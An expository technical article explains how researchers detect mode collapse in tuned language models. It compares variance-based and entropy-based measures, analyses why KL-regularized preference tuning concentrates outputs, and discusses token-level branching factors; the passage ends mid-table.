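# Entropy and variance as measures of output concentration: detecting mode collapse in tuned language models

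## Mode collapse in tuned models and the two kinds of measure

Mode collapse occurs when a language model concentrates its answers on a few of the many it could give. For example, a chatbot asked twenty times for a short story premise might mostly give variations on the same two. This happens mainly after developers tune a model to follow instructions and please its users. The raw text predictor they start from usually gives more varied answers. Researchers detect the loss of variety with two kinds of measure, one based on variance, which is how far apart the outputs lie, and the other on entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. The two can move in opposite directions on the same model.

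### The output distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the step repeats with the new token added to the text. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$q(y \mid x) = \prod_t q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

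where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens that come before the $t$-th. So every prompt comes with a probability distribution over all possible responses, the *output distribution*.

The sampling settings help determine that distribution. Temperature rescales the model's token probabilities before each draw. Values below 1 favour the likelier tokens, and a value of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Top-p discards the least likely tokens, keeping just enough of the likeliest ones to make up a set share of the probability. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. They used these settings even for a model whose usual temperature is 1.0, so that every model in the comparison ran under the same conditions.

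A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to write out its output distribution in full, so researchers sample from it. They run the same prompt many times independently and study the set of responses (Karouzos and colleagues use 16 per prompt). A single response, however good, reveals almost nothing about the distribution. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on measurement failures in AI systems, applies this point to mode collapse during reinforcement learning. The reward rises, and scores for individual outputs cannot detect the collapse because each remaining output is good and scores well.

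### How tuning changes the distribution

Developers build a model in stages. In *pretraining*, they train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces the *base model*. The main part of pretraining for Olmo 3, a family of models with openly released weights and data, used 6 trillion tokens.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model further with the same kind of objective, on a much smaller set of demonstrations that each pair a prompt with a good response. The demonstrations for one version of Olmo 3 were about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models.

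*Preference tuning* uses judgements of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the judgements to fit a reward model that scores responses, then adjust the language model until its responses score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the judgements. A *tuned model* is one that has gone through SFT, preference tuning or both.

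There is a simple reason to expect RLHF to concentrate the distribution. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another), to hold the model near its SFT starting point. The best possible policy under that objective has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

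where $r$ is the reward. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used $\beta = 0.05$. At that value, take two responses that were equally likely after SFT and suppose the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher. The optimum makes it $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as the other. A small preference becomes near-certainty. The formula also suggests that a larger $\beta$ should preserve more variety, but when Kirk and colleagues raised it, the variety of responses to each prompt went down further. The theory is at best a partial guide to what training does.

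### Modes, and why losing them matters

A *mode* is a group of outputs that count as the same answer or idea and carry noticeable probability. Two stories about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter would normally belong to one mode, even if they share few sentences. *Mode collapse* is the concentration of the output distribution on fewer modes than a stated reference has. A model that always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has a single mode, but it has not collapsed relative to a group of well-informed people, who would all give the same answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines mode collapse as a model repeating itself more often than the target population does, and over-dispersion as a model repeating itself less often. Other work uses the base model or the model after SFT as the reference.

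The harm is easiest to see in creative work. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* describes writing that starts to sound the same and models that write only rhyming poetry. Mode collapse also concerns social scientists, some of whom would like to use models in place of human participants. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* points out that a synthetic population is a valid substitute only if it captures the diversity of the people it replaces. A simulated survey can get the average right and still lose most of the disagreement. On contested moral and political questions, a collapsed model may give every user the same perspective.

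Mode collapse also makes repeated attempts at hard problems less likely to succeed, and single-attempt accuracy understates the loss. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, sixteen attempts include at least one correct answer with probability $1 - 0.9^{16}$, about 81%. If tuning then moves that tenth of the probability onto the model's usual wrong answer, the success rate on a single attempt falls by ten percentage points, while the success rate over sixteen attempts falls from 81% to zero.

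The term "mode collapse" came from image generation, where some networks got stuck producing a few kinds of picture. In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher Janus applied it to OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 in a Conjecture post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*. When asked "are bugs real?", the model gave nearly the same noncommittal reply every time. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while an older base model was fairly close to uniform. Janus blamed RLHF but later corrected the post, since text-davinci-002 had apparently never gone through RLHF. Another post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, disputed the role of RLHF on other grounds. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect systematically by training a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and drawing 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. After RLHF the summaries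 of a given post were much less varied than after SFT alone, both in their word sequences and in their meaning as represented by an embedding model. A measure that counts contradictions and entailments between outputs showed no meaningful difference. Initial experiments on instruction following showed none either, perhaps because the measures suit short texts and those responses were long. The models in both Janus's post and Kirk and colleagues' study are now several generations old.

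### Measures built on distance

To speak of how far apart two texts lie, one has to place them in a space. The usual tool is an *embedding*, a vector that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. Write $e$ for the embedding of a sampled output and $\mu$ for the average embedding. The *variance* is the mean squared distance from the average:

$$\text{Var} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e - \mu \rVert^2$$

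The *mean pairwise distance* is the average distance between two independently sampled outputs, $\mathbb{E}[d(Y, Y')]$. Researchers estimate it by averaging over all pairs of outputs in a sample. The distance $d$ is usually cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two outputs' embeddings. It is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Kirk and colleagues used this measure to assess how much outputs vary in meaning, as did Karouzos and colleagues.

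If output embeddings $e$ have length 1 and mean $\mu$, their mean pairwise cosine distance equals their variance. The cosine of two unit vectors is their dot product, so the expected distance between independent samples is $1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2$. The variance, $\mathbb{E}\lVert e - \mu \rVert^2$, expands to $\mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2$, which is also $1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2$ because every $e$ has length 1.

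A small invented example makes the numbers concrete. Suppose a model, when someone asks it for the setting of a story, answers "a lighthouse" with probability 1/2, "a railway station" with probability 1/4, and "a desert" and "a submarine" with probability 1/8 each. Suppose first that the four are entirely unrelated, so that their embeddings stand at right angles. The squared length of the average embedding is

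$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{64} + \tfrac{1}{64} = \tfrac{11}{32}$$

and the variance, which is also the mean pairwise distance, is $21/32$, about 0.66.

An embedding model might well place the lighthouse and the submarine close together, because both are associated with the sea. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, the mean pairwise distance drops to about 0.56, even though the language model still gives the same four answers at the same rates.

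### Measures built on probability

Entropy needs no space. It needs a list of distinct outcomes and their probabilities. *Shannon entropy* is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and its unit, with the logarithm in base 2, is the bit. For the four settings it comes to $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 = 1.75$ bits. Claude Shannon worked through these same probabilities in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), with letters in place of answers, and gave the result a practical meaning. Encode the commonest letter as 0, the next as 10, and the last two as 110 and 111. A long message then takes 1.75 binary digits per letter on average, and no code can do better.

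Shannon entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain. With $n$ possible outcomes, it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 n$, when all are equally likely. Shifting probability from a more likely outcome to a less likely one raises entropy if it brings their probabilities closer together. Entropy does not depend on the distance between outcomes, so moving two answers, such as a submarine and a lighthouse, closer together leaves it unchanged as long as they still count as different answers.

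The *Rényi entropies* are a family that contains Shannon's. The entropy of order $\alpha$ is

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log_2 \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}$$

with Shannon entropy as the limit when $\alpha$ approaches 1. A higher order gives more weight to common outcomes. Order 2 has an especially plain reading, because the sum inside the logarithm is the *collision probability*

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

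the chance that two independent samples are the same outcome. For the story settings $C = 11/32$, about 0.34. The same fraction turned up in the variance, and for a reason: when all distinct answers lie at right angles, mean pairwise distance equals $1 - C$. Distance and probability come apart only once some answers are closer to each other than others.

Bits are hard to picture, so it helps to convert an entropy into an *effective number*, also called a Hill number:

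$$D_\alpha = 2^{H_\alpha}$$

*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains the effective number as the number of types that a virtual collection, with every type equally common, would need to match the diversity of the real one. At order 2, the effective number is $1/C$.

| Order | What it depends on | Entropy of the example (bits) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
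| 0 | how many answers have any probability at all | 2 | 4 |
| 1 (Shannon) | all answers, in proportion to their probability | 1.75 | 3.36 |
| 2 | the chance that two samples match | 1.54 | 2.91 |
| infinity | the probability of the commonest answer | 1 | 2 |

The spread in the last column is modest because the example is fairly balanced, but it can be much larger when one category dominates. In *Entropy and Diversity*, Leinster (2020) counts eight living species of great ape and notes that 99.99% of individual apes are human. The effective number of species is therefore 8 at order 0 but almost exactly 1 at nearly every other order.

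Effective numbers also make a model easy to compare with its target. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by the target's. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the target, and they count any ratio above 1 as mode collapse. If the target for the story prompt were a group of people who chose the four settings equally often, its collision probability would be 1/4, and the model's ratio would be 1.375.

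Finally, suppose another round of tuning removed two of the four settings and left the other two at one half each. Shannon entropy would fall from 1.75 bits to 1, and the effective number at order 1 from 3.36 to 2. The entropy of order infinity would not change, because the most common answer would still have probability one half. The mean pairwise distance would depend on which two settings remained and where the embedding model placed them. Someone with a tuned model and a few dozen samples from it needs to know which measure will reliably drop when the model keeps only a few of its answers.

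## Why variance can rise while entropy falls

Variance does not always fall when entropy does. Suppose someone asks a model to rate a film from 1 to 10, and the model gives each rating equally often. The average is 5.5, the variance is 8.25 and the Shannon entropy is $\log_2 10$, about 3.32 bits. Now suppose tuning leaves only two of the ratings, each with probability one half. Entropy drops to 1 bit whichever two remain, but the variance depends on how far apart they are. If 1 and 10 remain, every output lies 4.5 from the average, so the variance rises to $4.5^2 = 20.25$. If 5 and 6 remain, it falls to 0.25.

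The same effect occurs when the distances are not squared. The mean pairwise distance on the same line starts at 3.3, then rises to 4.5 in one case and falls to 0.5 in the other. The effect also occurs when distances are bounded, as they are for embeddings of length 1, which lie on a sphere. If the ten answers are unit vectors along a quarter circle, at 0°, 10°, 20° and so on up to 90°, the mean pairwise cosine distance also rises in one case and falls in the other, as the variance did on the line.

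| Output distribution | Variance on the line | Mean cosine distance on the quarter circle | Shannon entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten answers, equally likely | 8.25 | 0.23 | 3.32 |
| only the two end answers | 20.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| only the two middle answers | 0.25 | 0.008 | 1 |

Variance is a fair measure of whether a model's film ratings have become polarised, which a researcher may well want to know. But it poorly reflects how many different answers the model still gives.

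Physicists have met the same problem when describing a particle's position. Bialynicki-Birula and Rudnicki (2010), in *Entropic Uncertainty Relations in Quantum Physics*, compare a particle that is equally likely to be anywhere in a box with one that can only be in the leftmost or rightmost quarter. An observer knows more about where the second particle is, yet the variance of its position is 7/4 that of the first. If the box is divided into four equal bins, entropy falls from 2 bits for the first particle to 1 bit for the second.

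In another of their examples, nearly all the probability sits in one region of length about $L$, and a share of $1/N$ sits in an outlying region roughly $NL$ away. As $N$ grows, the outlying region matters less for guessing the position and its contribution to the entropy shrinks to zero, but the standard deviation grows like $L\sqrt{N}$. Occasional garbled responses from a model have a similar effect, although cosine distance limits it, because no cosine distance exceeds 2 and an output with probability 1% takes part in only about 2% of pairs.

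Bialynicki-Birula and Rudnicki also point out that a standard deviation requires some distance between events, and sometimes no sensible one exists. Their example is the letters of the alphabet, to which Shannon first applied entropy.

### Concentration in a small set

I. I. Hirschman Jr. gave the general reason in *A note on entropy* (1957). He treated entropy as describing how concentrated a distribution is in a set of small measure, meaning small total size, such as length on a line, area in a plane, or the number of items in a list of answers. (His entropy had the opposite sign to Shannon's, so a higher value meant more concentration.) Later accounts of the paper draw the corollary that this small set can be in several pieces, any distance apart. Low variance, by contrast, requires most of the probability to lie near a single point, the average.

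The uncertainty principle is the rule that a function and its Fourier transform (its breakdown into waves) cannot both be sharply concentrated. Folland and Sitaram (1997) recount in *The Uncertainty Principle* that Hirschman proved a version with entropies in place of variances and conjectured a sharper one, which others later proved. The sharper version implies Heisenberg's inequality for variances.

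Rearranging a distribution makes the corollary exact. If we cut the distribution into pieces and slide them around without stretching or overlapping them, the total length of the regions where the density exceeds $t$ stays the same for every height $t$. Two distributions related in this way are called *equimeasurable*. The Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ depends only on the sum (or integral) of $p^\alpha$, which sliding the pieces doesn't change, so the entropy stays the same too. *Forward and Reverse Entropy Power Inequalities in Convex Geometry* (2016) states this result for every order from 0 to infinity, with a limiting argument for Shannon entropy at order 1. The fact is elementary, but *Beyond the entropy power inequality, via rearrangements* (2013) remarks that nobody seemed to have written it down explicitly for Shannon entropy.

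Unlike entropy, variance depends on where the pieces of a distribution sit. It is smallest when the densest pieces are in the middle and the density falls away on both sides. On an unbounded line, moving the pieces farther apart can increase it without limit. For example, moving two equal point masses from 1 unit apart to 1,000 units apart multiplies the variance by a million but leaves every Rényi entropy at 1 bit.

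Smooth peaks behave in almost the same way. ThatsMaths' *Twin Peaks Entropy* follows an equal mixture of two normal distributions, each with variance 1, as their centres move apart. When the peaks coincide, the entropy is about 1.42 in natural units. Once they are well separated it levels off at that value plus $\log 2$, which is one extra bit for the choice of peak. The variance of the mixture is $1 + \Delta^2/4$ at a separation of $\Delta$, so it is 26 at a separation of 10 and 101 at a separation of 20. (The post gives the growth as $\Delta^2/2$, which is twice the correct figure.)

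Distance does affect the entropy of this mixture while the peaks overlap, and the extra bit gradually disappears as they merge. *Revising the Musical Equal Temperament* (2015) uses this to find harmonious tunings, since overlapping peaks in the spectrum of two notes lower the entropy. For a language model, the counterpart of merging is deciding that two outputs are close enough to count as the same answer. Once outputs are grouped this way, moving the answers further apart does not change the entropy.

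Hirschman's remark needs one qualification. Campbell (1966), in *Exponential Entropy as a Measure of Extent of a Distribution*, studies $e^H$, with $H$ in natural units, as a measure of how much room a distribution takes up. For a list of answers, this is the effective number at order 1. Campbell shows that a small value does not always mean that nearly all the probability lies in a small set. In his example, half the probability sits in an interval of length $1/(2n)$ and the other half is spread evenly over an interval of length $1/2$. As $n$ grows, $e^H$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, even though half the probability remains spread over the longer interval. A small value at order 1 therefore guarantees only that some of the probability is highly concentrated, whereas a small value at a Rényi order below 1 guarantees that nearly all of it lies in a small set.

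If a model gives one answer half the time and spreads the other half evenly over 1,024 others, its Shannon entropy is 6 bits, the same as if it chose evenly among 64 answers. That comparison is misleading because one answer makes up half the outputs, and the rest are spread over far more than 64.

### A bound that works in one direction

Variance and entropy are not free to take any pair of values. Variance puts a ceiling on entropy. For a density $p$ on a line with variance $V$, the entropy $h = -\int p \log_2 p$ satisfies

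$$h \le \tfrac12 \log_2(2\pi e V)$$

with equality only for a normal distribution. The proof takes a few lines. Let $g$ be the normal density with the same mean and variance as $p$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from $g$ is never negative, so

$$0 \le \int p \log_2 \frac{p}{g} = -h - \int p \log_2 g$$

The logarithm of a normal density is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from the mean. Its average under $p$ therefore depends only on the variance, and $-\int p \log_2 g$ equals $\tfrac12 \log_2(2\pi e V)$. Folland and Sitaram credit the bound to Shannon but note that he found the normal distribution was a critical point without showing that it was the maximum.

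According to *Measurement uncertainty relations* (2013), Hirschman used a more general form: he looked for the highest entropy a distribution can have when the average of $|x|^\alpha$ is fixed, for any power $\alpha$. So a small average distance from a fixed point limits entropy, just as a small average squared distance does.

For a density, $h$ depends on the unit of length. Switching from metres to millimetres adds $\log_2 1000$, about 10 bits. To turn the bound into a statement about how many answers a model gives, one has to fix how far apart different answers lie. If they sit on whole numbers, the ceiling is

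$$H \le \tfrac12 \log_2\!\left[2\pi e\left(V + \tfrac{1}{12}\right)\right]$$

*Entropy Rate Bounds via Second-Order Statistics* (2022) traces this inequality to unpublished work by Massey and by Willems. For the ten equally likely ratings, with variance 8.25, the upper bound is 3.58 bits, close to the true entropy of 3.32. For the two middle ratings it is 1.25 bits, and the true entropy is 1. For the two end ratings, however, the bound rises to 4.22 bits, while the true entropy is still 1. *Variations on a Theme by Massey* (2021) proves a sharper inequality, replacing the $1/12$ with a correction that shrinks exponentially as the variance grows. This lowers the bound for the two middle ratings to 1.07 bits.

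At a fixed resolution, low variance therefore implies low entropy. Higher variance raises the maximum possible entropy, but the actual entropy can still be low.

For some shapes of distribution, variance also sets a lower limit on entropy. A log-concave density, one whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere, has a single hump and no heavy tails. *Minimum entropy of a log-concave variable for fixed variance* (2023) studies the lowest entropy that such a density can have. At a given variance, the entropies of log-concave densities fall within a narrow range. For example, an exponential density has only about 0.6 bits less entropy than a normal density with the same variance. If a model's outputs followed a log-concave density, variance and entropy would therefore give similar measures of their concentration. A density with two separated peaks is not log-concave, and its entropy has no lower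 limit at a given variance.

The ceiling is also less useful for text than for ratings, because text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and many distinct points can then sit close together. For example, 100 equally likely answers that share a topic and a format might have a cosine similarity of 0.95 between every pair. Their mean pairwise distance would be just under 0.05, although their entropy would be 6.64 bits. A low mean distance is evidence of collapse only if the embedding is known to keep different answers well apart.

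### Both measures as averages over pairs

In the example of the four story settings, 11/32 appeared in both the variance and the collision probability. These two quantities are connected in general, and the connection shows where variance and entropy differ.

Variance is an average over pairs in disguise. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent samples from the same distribution in any ordinary space, then

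$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - Y \rVert^2 = 2\,\text{Var}$$

because the cross terms reduce to the squared length of the mean. *Variance in a Metric Space* (2017) gives a definition of variance that works even where points cannot be averaged, and agrees with the usual one for random vectors. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, which is why their mean cosine distance equals their variance, $1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2$.

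Now replace the text embedding with the plainest one possible, in which each distinct answer gets an axis of its own. The vector for the third answer has a 1 in the third place and 0 everywhere else. Such vectors, which programmers call *one-hot*, have length 1, and any two different ones are at right angles. Their mean is just the list of probabilities $(p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n)$, with squared length $\sum_i p_i^2$, which is the collision probability $C$. The variance is therefore

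$$\text{Var} = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 = 1 - C$$

and the entropy of order 2 is $-\log_2(1 - \text{Var})$. Collision entropy is itself a function of a variance. Ellerman (2021), in *Variance vs entropy of one-hot vectors*, derives this and adds that the same expression can never exceed the Shannon entropy. With one-hot vectors, variance and collision entropy always rank two output distributions in the same order. Both pairs of film ratings, the ends and the middle, have a one-hot variance of 0.5, down from 0.9 for all ten.

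The real difference is therefore whether distance between outcomes counts. A single formula covers both cases:

$$Q = \sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

If the distance $d_{ij}$ is 1 for every pair of different answers, $Q$ is $1 - C$. If $d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between their embeddings, $Q$ is the mean pairwise cosine distance. Kernels allow choices of distance between these two extremes. *History of the Logical Entropy Formula* traces the equal-distance version to the statistician Corrado Gini in 1912, and the general version to C. R. Rao in 1982, who called it quadratic entropy.

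Economists measure how concentrated an industry is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. This is the collision probability of the shares, the chance that two randomly chosen units of sales went to the same firm. The economist Albert O. Hirschman proposed the square root of this sum in 1945 as an index of trade concentration, and Orris Herfindahl proposed the sum itself for industries in 1950. Neither proposal was related to I. I. Hirschman's paper on entropy. Alan Turing had also used the sum in wartime codebreaking, under the name "repeat rate".

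Splitting $Q$ into two factors shows when the mean pairwise distance will rise during a collapse. Write $\bar d$ for the average distance between two samples, counting only the pairs in which the answers differ. Then

$$Q = (1 - C)\,\bar d$$

Collapse lowers $1 - C$ because two samples match more often, but $\bar d$ can rise or fall. When ten equally likely answers shrink to two, $1 - C$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the mean distance rises if $\bar d$ grows more than 1.8-fold. On the quarter circle, reducing the ten answers to the two at the ends multiplies $\bar d$ by about 4.

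The factors also give a version of the one-way bound that does not depend on the number of dimensions. If different answers always lie at least $\delta$ apart, then $\bar d \ge \delta$ and

$$C \ge 1 - \frac{Q}{\delta}$$

If an embedding keeps different answers at least $\delta = 0.3$ apart and the mean distance between samples is 0.06, two samples must match at least 80% of the time. Without a known $\delta$, the same mean distance could come from hundreds of similar answers.

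Even when all the answers are at right angles, mean distance has a weakness. It saturates. With $m$ equally likely answers, $C = 1/m$ and the mean distance is

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}$$

| Equally likely answers at right angles | Mean pairwise distance | Shannon entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 9.97 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |

A model that goes from 100 modes to 10 loses nine tenths of its variety, but its mean distance falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, which a reader of a results table could easily mistake for a minor change. The distance moves in the right direction here, and only its scale is misleading. Converting it to the effective number $1/(1 - Q)$ recovers 100 and 10.

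The conversion stops working if unrelated answers have some similarity. Suppose every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.7, perhaps because all the answers are short stories in English. The mean distance falls from 0.297 to 0.270 as 100 answers become 10, and the conversion gives effective numbers of 1.42 and 1.37.

### How preference tuning can leave scattered modes

This matters because preference tuning does not guarantee that a model's answers will lie close together. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty keeps the tuned model close to a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Under this penalty, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. The formula does not include an answer's distance from the other answers. DPO has the same optimum.

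Suppose the ten film ratings are again equally likely under the reference model, two of them earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, with $\beta = 0.25$. The reward multiplies the probability of each of the two by $e^4$, about 54.6. Once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, each rewarded rating has a probability of 0.466 and each of the other eight about 0.0085. The Shannon entropy is 1.50 bits whichever two ratings are rewarded.

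| Ratings that earn the reward | Shannon entropy (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| none (the reference model) | 3.32 | 8.25 |
| 1 and 10 | 1.50 | 19.2 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.50 | 0.93 |
| 10 only | 1.04 | 3.98 |

When only the lowest and highest ratings earn the reward, a perfect optimiser more than doubles the variance and cuts the entropy by more than half. Both measures fall when only one rating earns the reward.

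The example with two ends relies on the ratings 1 and 10 earning the same reward. If 10 earned 1 and 1 earned 0.8, then at $\beta = 0.05$ the optimum would make 10 about 55 times as likely as 1. Entropy would be 0.13 bits and the variance about 1.4, so either measure would reveal the collapse. Scattered modes persist only if their rewards differ by little compared with $\beta$, or if their reference probabilities happen to offset the difference.

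GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this happens less often than one would hope. Their tool is the ratio between the probabilities of two answers at the optimum, where the normalising constant cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

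They call the optimum multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability. Two common situations prevent this. The first is a weak penalty combined with varying rewards. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as one with the same reference probability. The second is equal rewards combined with very different reference probabilities, which is typical of mathematics problems, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. The reward term is then zero, so a correct answer that was 15 times rarer than another in the reference model remains 15 times rarer, whatever the value of $\beta$.

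Two answers that differ in both reward and reference probability are equally likely at one value of $\beta$. In one simulation, the two best regions had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the region with the higher reward was less likely under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues calculated that the preference should flip at a $\beta$ of about 0.132, and it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10. They also analysed the penalty with the KL divergence reversed. The optimum then has a different form but can still concentrate on one mode for much the same reasons, although many researchers expect this direction to preserve more modes.

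"Designed to mode collapse" describes what the objective rewards under particular settings, and does not apply to every use of a KL penalty. With equal rewards and a balanced reference model, the optimum keeps all the good answers. The 2026 conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes a weaker claim than the title, stating that under common settings the target distributions "tend to" concentrate on a single high-reward region.

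*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It argues that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum. Both results are correct, but they use different meanings of collapse. In the example with ten ratings, all ten remain possible at any $\beta$ above zero. At $\beta = 0.05$, though, each unrewarded rating has a probability of about one in a billion, so it will almost never appear in samples, and someone measuring outputs would count that mode as lost.

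The pressure is even stronger without a KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that maximising reward alone turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to the objective of maximising expected reward. The KL penalty only counteracts this objective and needs careful tuning to prevent collapse. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

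GX-Chen and colleagues tested their argument by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. Across a range of values of $\beta$ and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the model already produced more often before this training. This collapse is stronger than the formula for the optimum predicts. At the optimum, the ratio of 1s to 2s should match the reference model's, and no run should settle on 2. Some of the collapse must therefore come from the training process.

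Their remedy changes the rewards. For every answer $y$ whose reward reaches a chosen threshold, they substitute

$$r(z) + \beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

where $z$ is one good answer that serves as an anchor. Put into the formula for the optimum, this cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all the good answers become equally likely. On the task with 1 and 2, many runs then produced the two numbers about equally often.

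They also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model, on creative prompts, and the measures disagreed in that experiment. The results cover the base model, an ordinary reinforcement learning method called RLOO, and the remedy with the KL penalty in each direction.

| Model | Diversity by embeddings | Mean number of functionally distinct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.220 | 4.01 |
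| RLOO | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| Remedy, usual KL direction | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| Remedy, opposite KL direction | 0.193 | 4.62 |

After ordinary training, embedding diversity and the number of distinct responses were both lower than for the base model, though the fall in distinct responses was well within the standard error of about 0.25. These prompts therefore gave no sign of the rise in distance that the film ratings show is possible. With the remedy, embedding diversity stayed below the base model's, while the number of distinct responses rose above it. The largest rise, from 4.01 to 4.62, is less than two standard errors of the difference. If the rise is real, the model was giving more kinds of response that lay closer together, and embedding diversity alone would have wrongly suggested a loss of variety.

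## Deciding which outputs count as the same

Entropy doesn't take into account how different outcomes are from each other, so its value depends on which outputs count as separate outcomes. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) shows five responses that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to the question "What's the best car to get in 2023?" No two have the same wording, yet all five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. The entropy of this sample is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, if each wording counts as a separate outcome, but zero if each car does. Both calculations are correct, but only the entropy over cars would reveal mode collapse.

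### Next tokens

The finest choice treats each token as an outcome. Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can compute the entropy of a single step exactly. The entropy of a whole text is the sum over its steps:

$$H(\text{text}) = \sum_t H(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where each term is an average over everything the model might have written up to that point.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, turn this sum into a *branching factor*,

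$$B = 2^{H(\text{text})/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens. It is the effective number of choices at a typical step, so a model that picks evenly between two tokens every time has a branching factor of 2. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt. For short responses they averaged the exact entropies of the steps. For long ones they used a cheaper substitute, minus the log probability of the sampled tokens divided by the length, which approaches the same value as the text grows.

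Tuned models typically had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of a response, the difference could be tenfold, for example 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. In one set of published checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor on story prompts from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO then lowered it to 2.17.

This method needs token probabilities, which some companies do not release. Its results are comparable only between models that divide text into tokens in the same way, since cutting the same texts into half as many tokens doubles the entropy per token. For a fixed distribution over texts, the formula therefore gives a higher branching factor when tokens are longer, although Yang and colleagues write that longer tokens tend to lower it. The branching factor also tends to fall as a text goes on, in base and tuned models alike,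 even when the prompt is a string of random characters, so a fair comparison uses the same range of token positions in each model's output.

Averaging entropy over tokens also makes a loss of ideas look small. Suppose a 200-token response begins with a choice among eight equally likely ideas, and tuning removes seven of them but changes nothing else. The entropy of the whole response falls by 3 bits, but that is only 0.015 bits per token, and the branching factor falls by about 1%.

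### Whole texts

Summing the token entropies without dividing by length gives the entropy over whole texts, where two responses are the same outcome only if they match exactly. One can estimate it by averaging $-\log_2 q(y \mid x)$ over sampled responses, which again requires the model's probabilities. Estimating it from how often each response appears doesn't work for anything much longer than a phrase, because nearly every response is unique. For example, sixteen different responses give an estimate of 4 bits, however many other texts the model could have written.

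A larger problem is that most of this entropy may come from wording. If each text expresses one idea, then choosing a text amounts to choosing an idea and then a way to phrase it, so

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{idea}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{idea})$$

By the chain rule for entropy, if each output expresses one idea, the entropy of the outputs is the entropy of the ideas plus the average entropy of the phrasings within each idea. These two terms can move in opposite directions. For example, if all ideas are equally likely, and so are all phrasings of an idea, a tuned model that produces fewer ideas but more phrasings of each has a lower first term and a higher second term.

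| Model | Ideas | Phrasings of each | H(idea) | H(wording given idea) | H(text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
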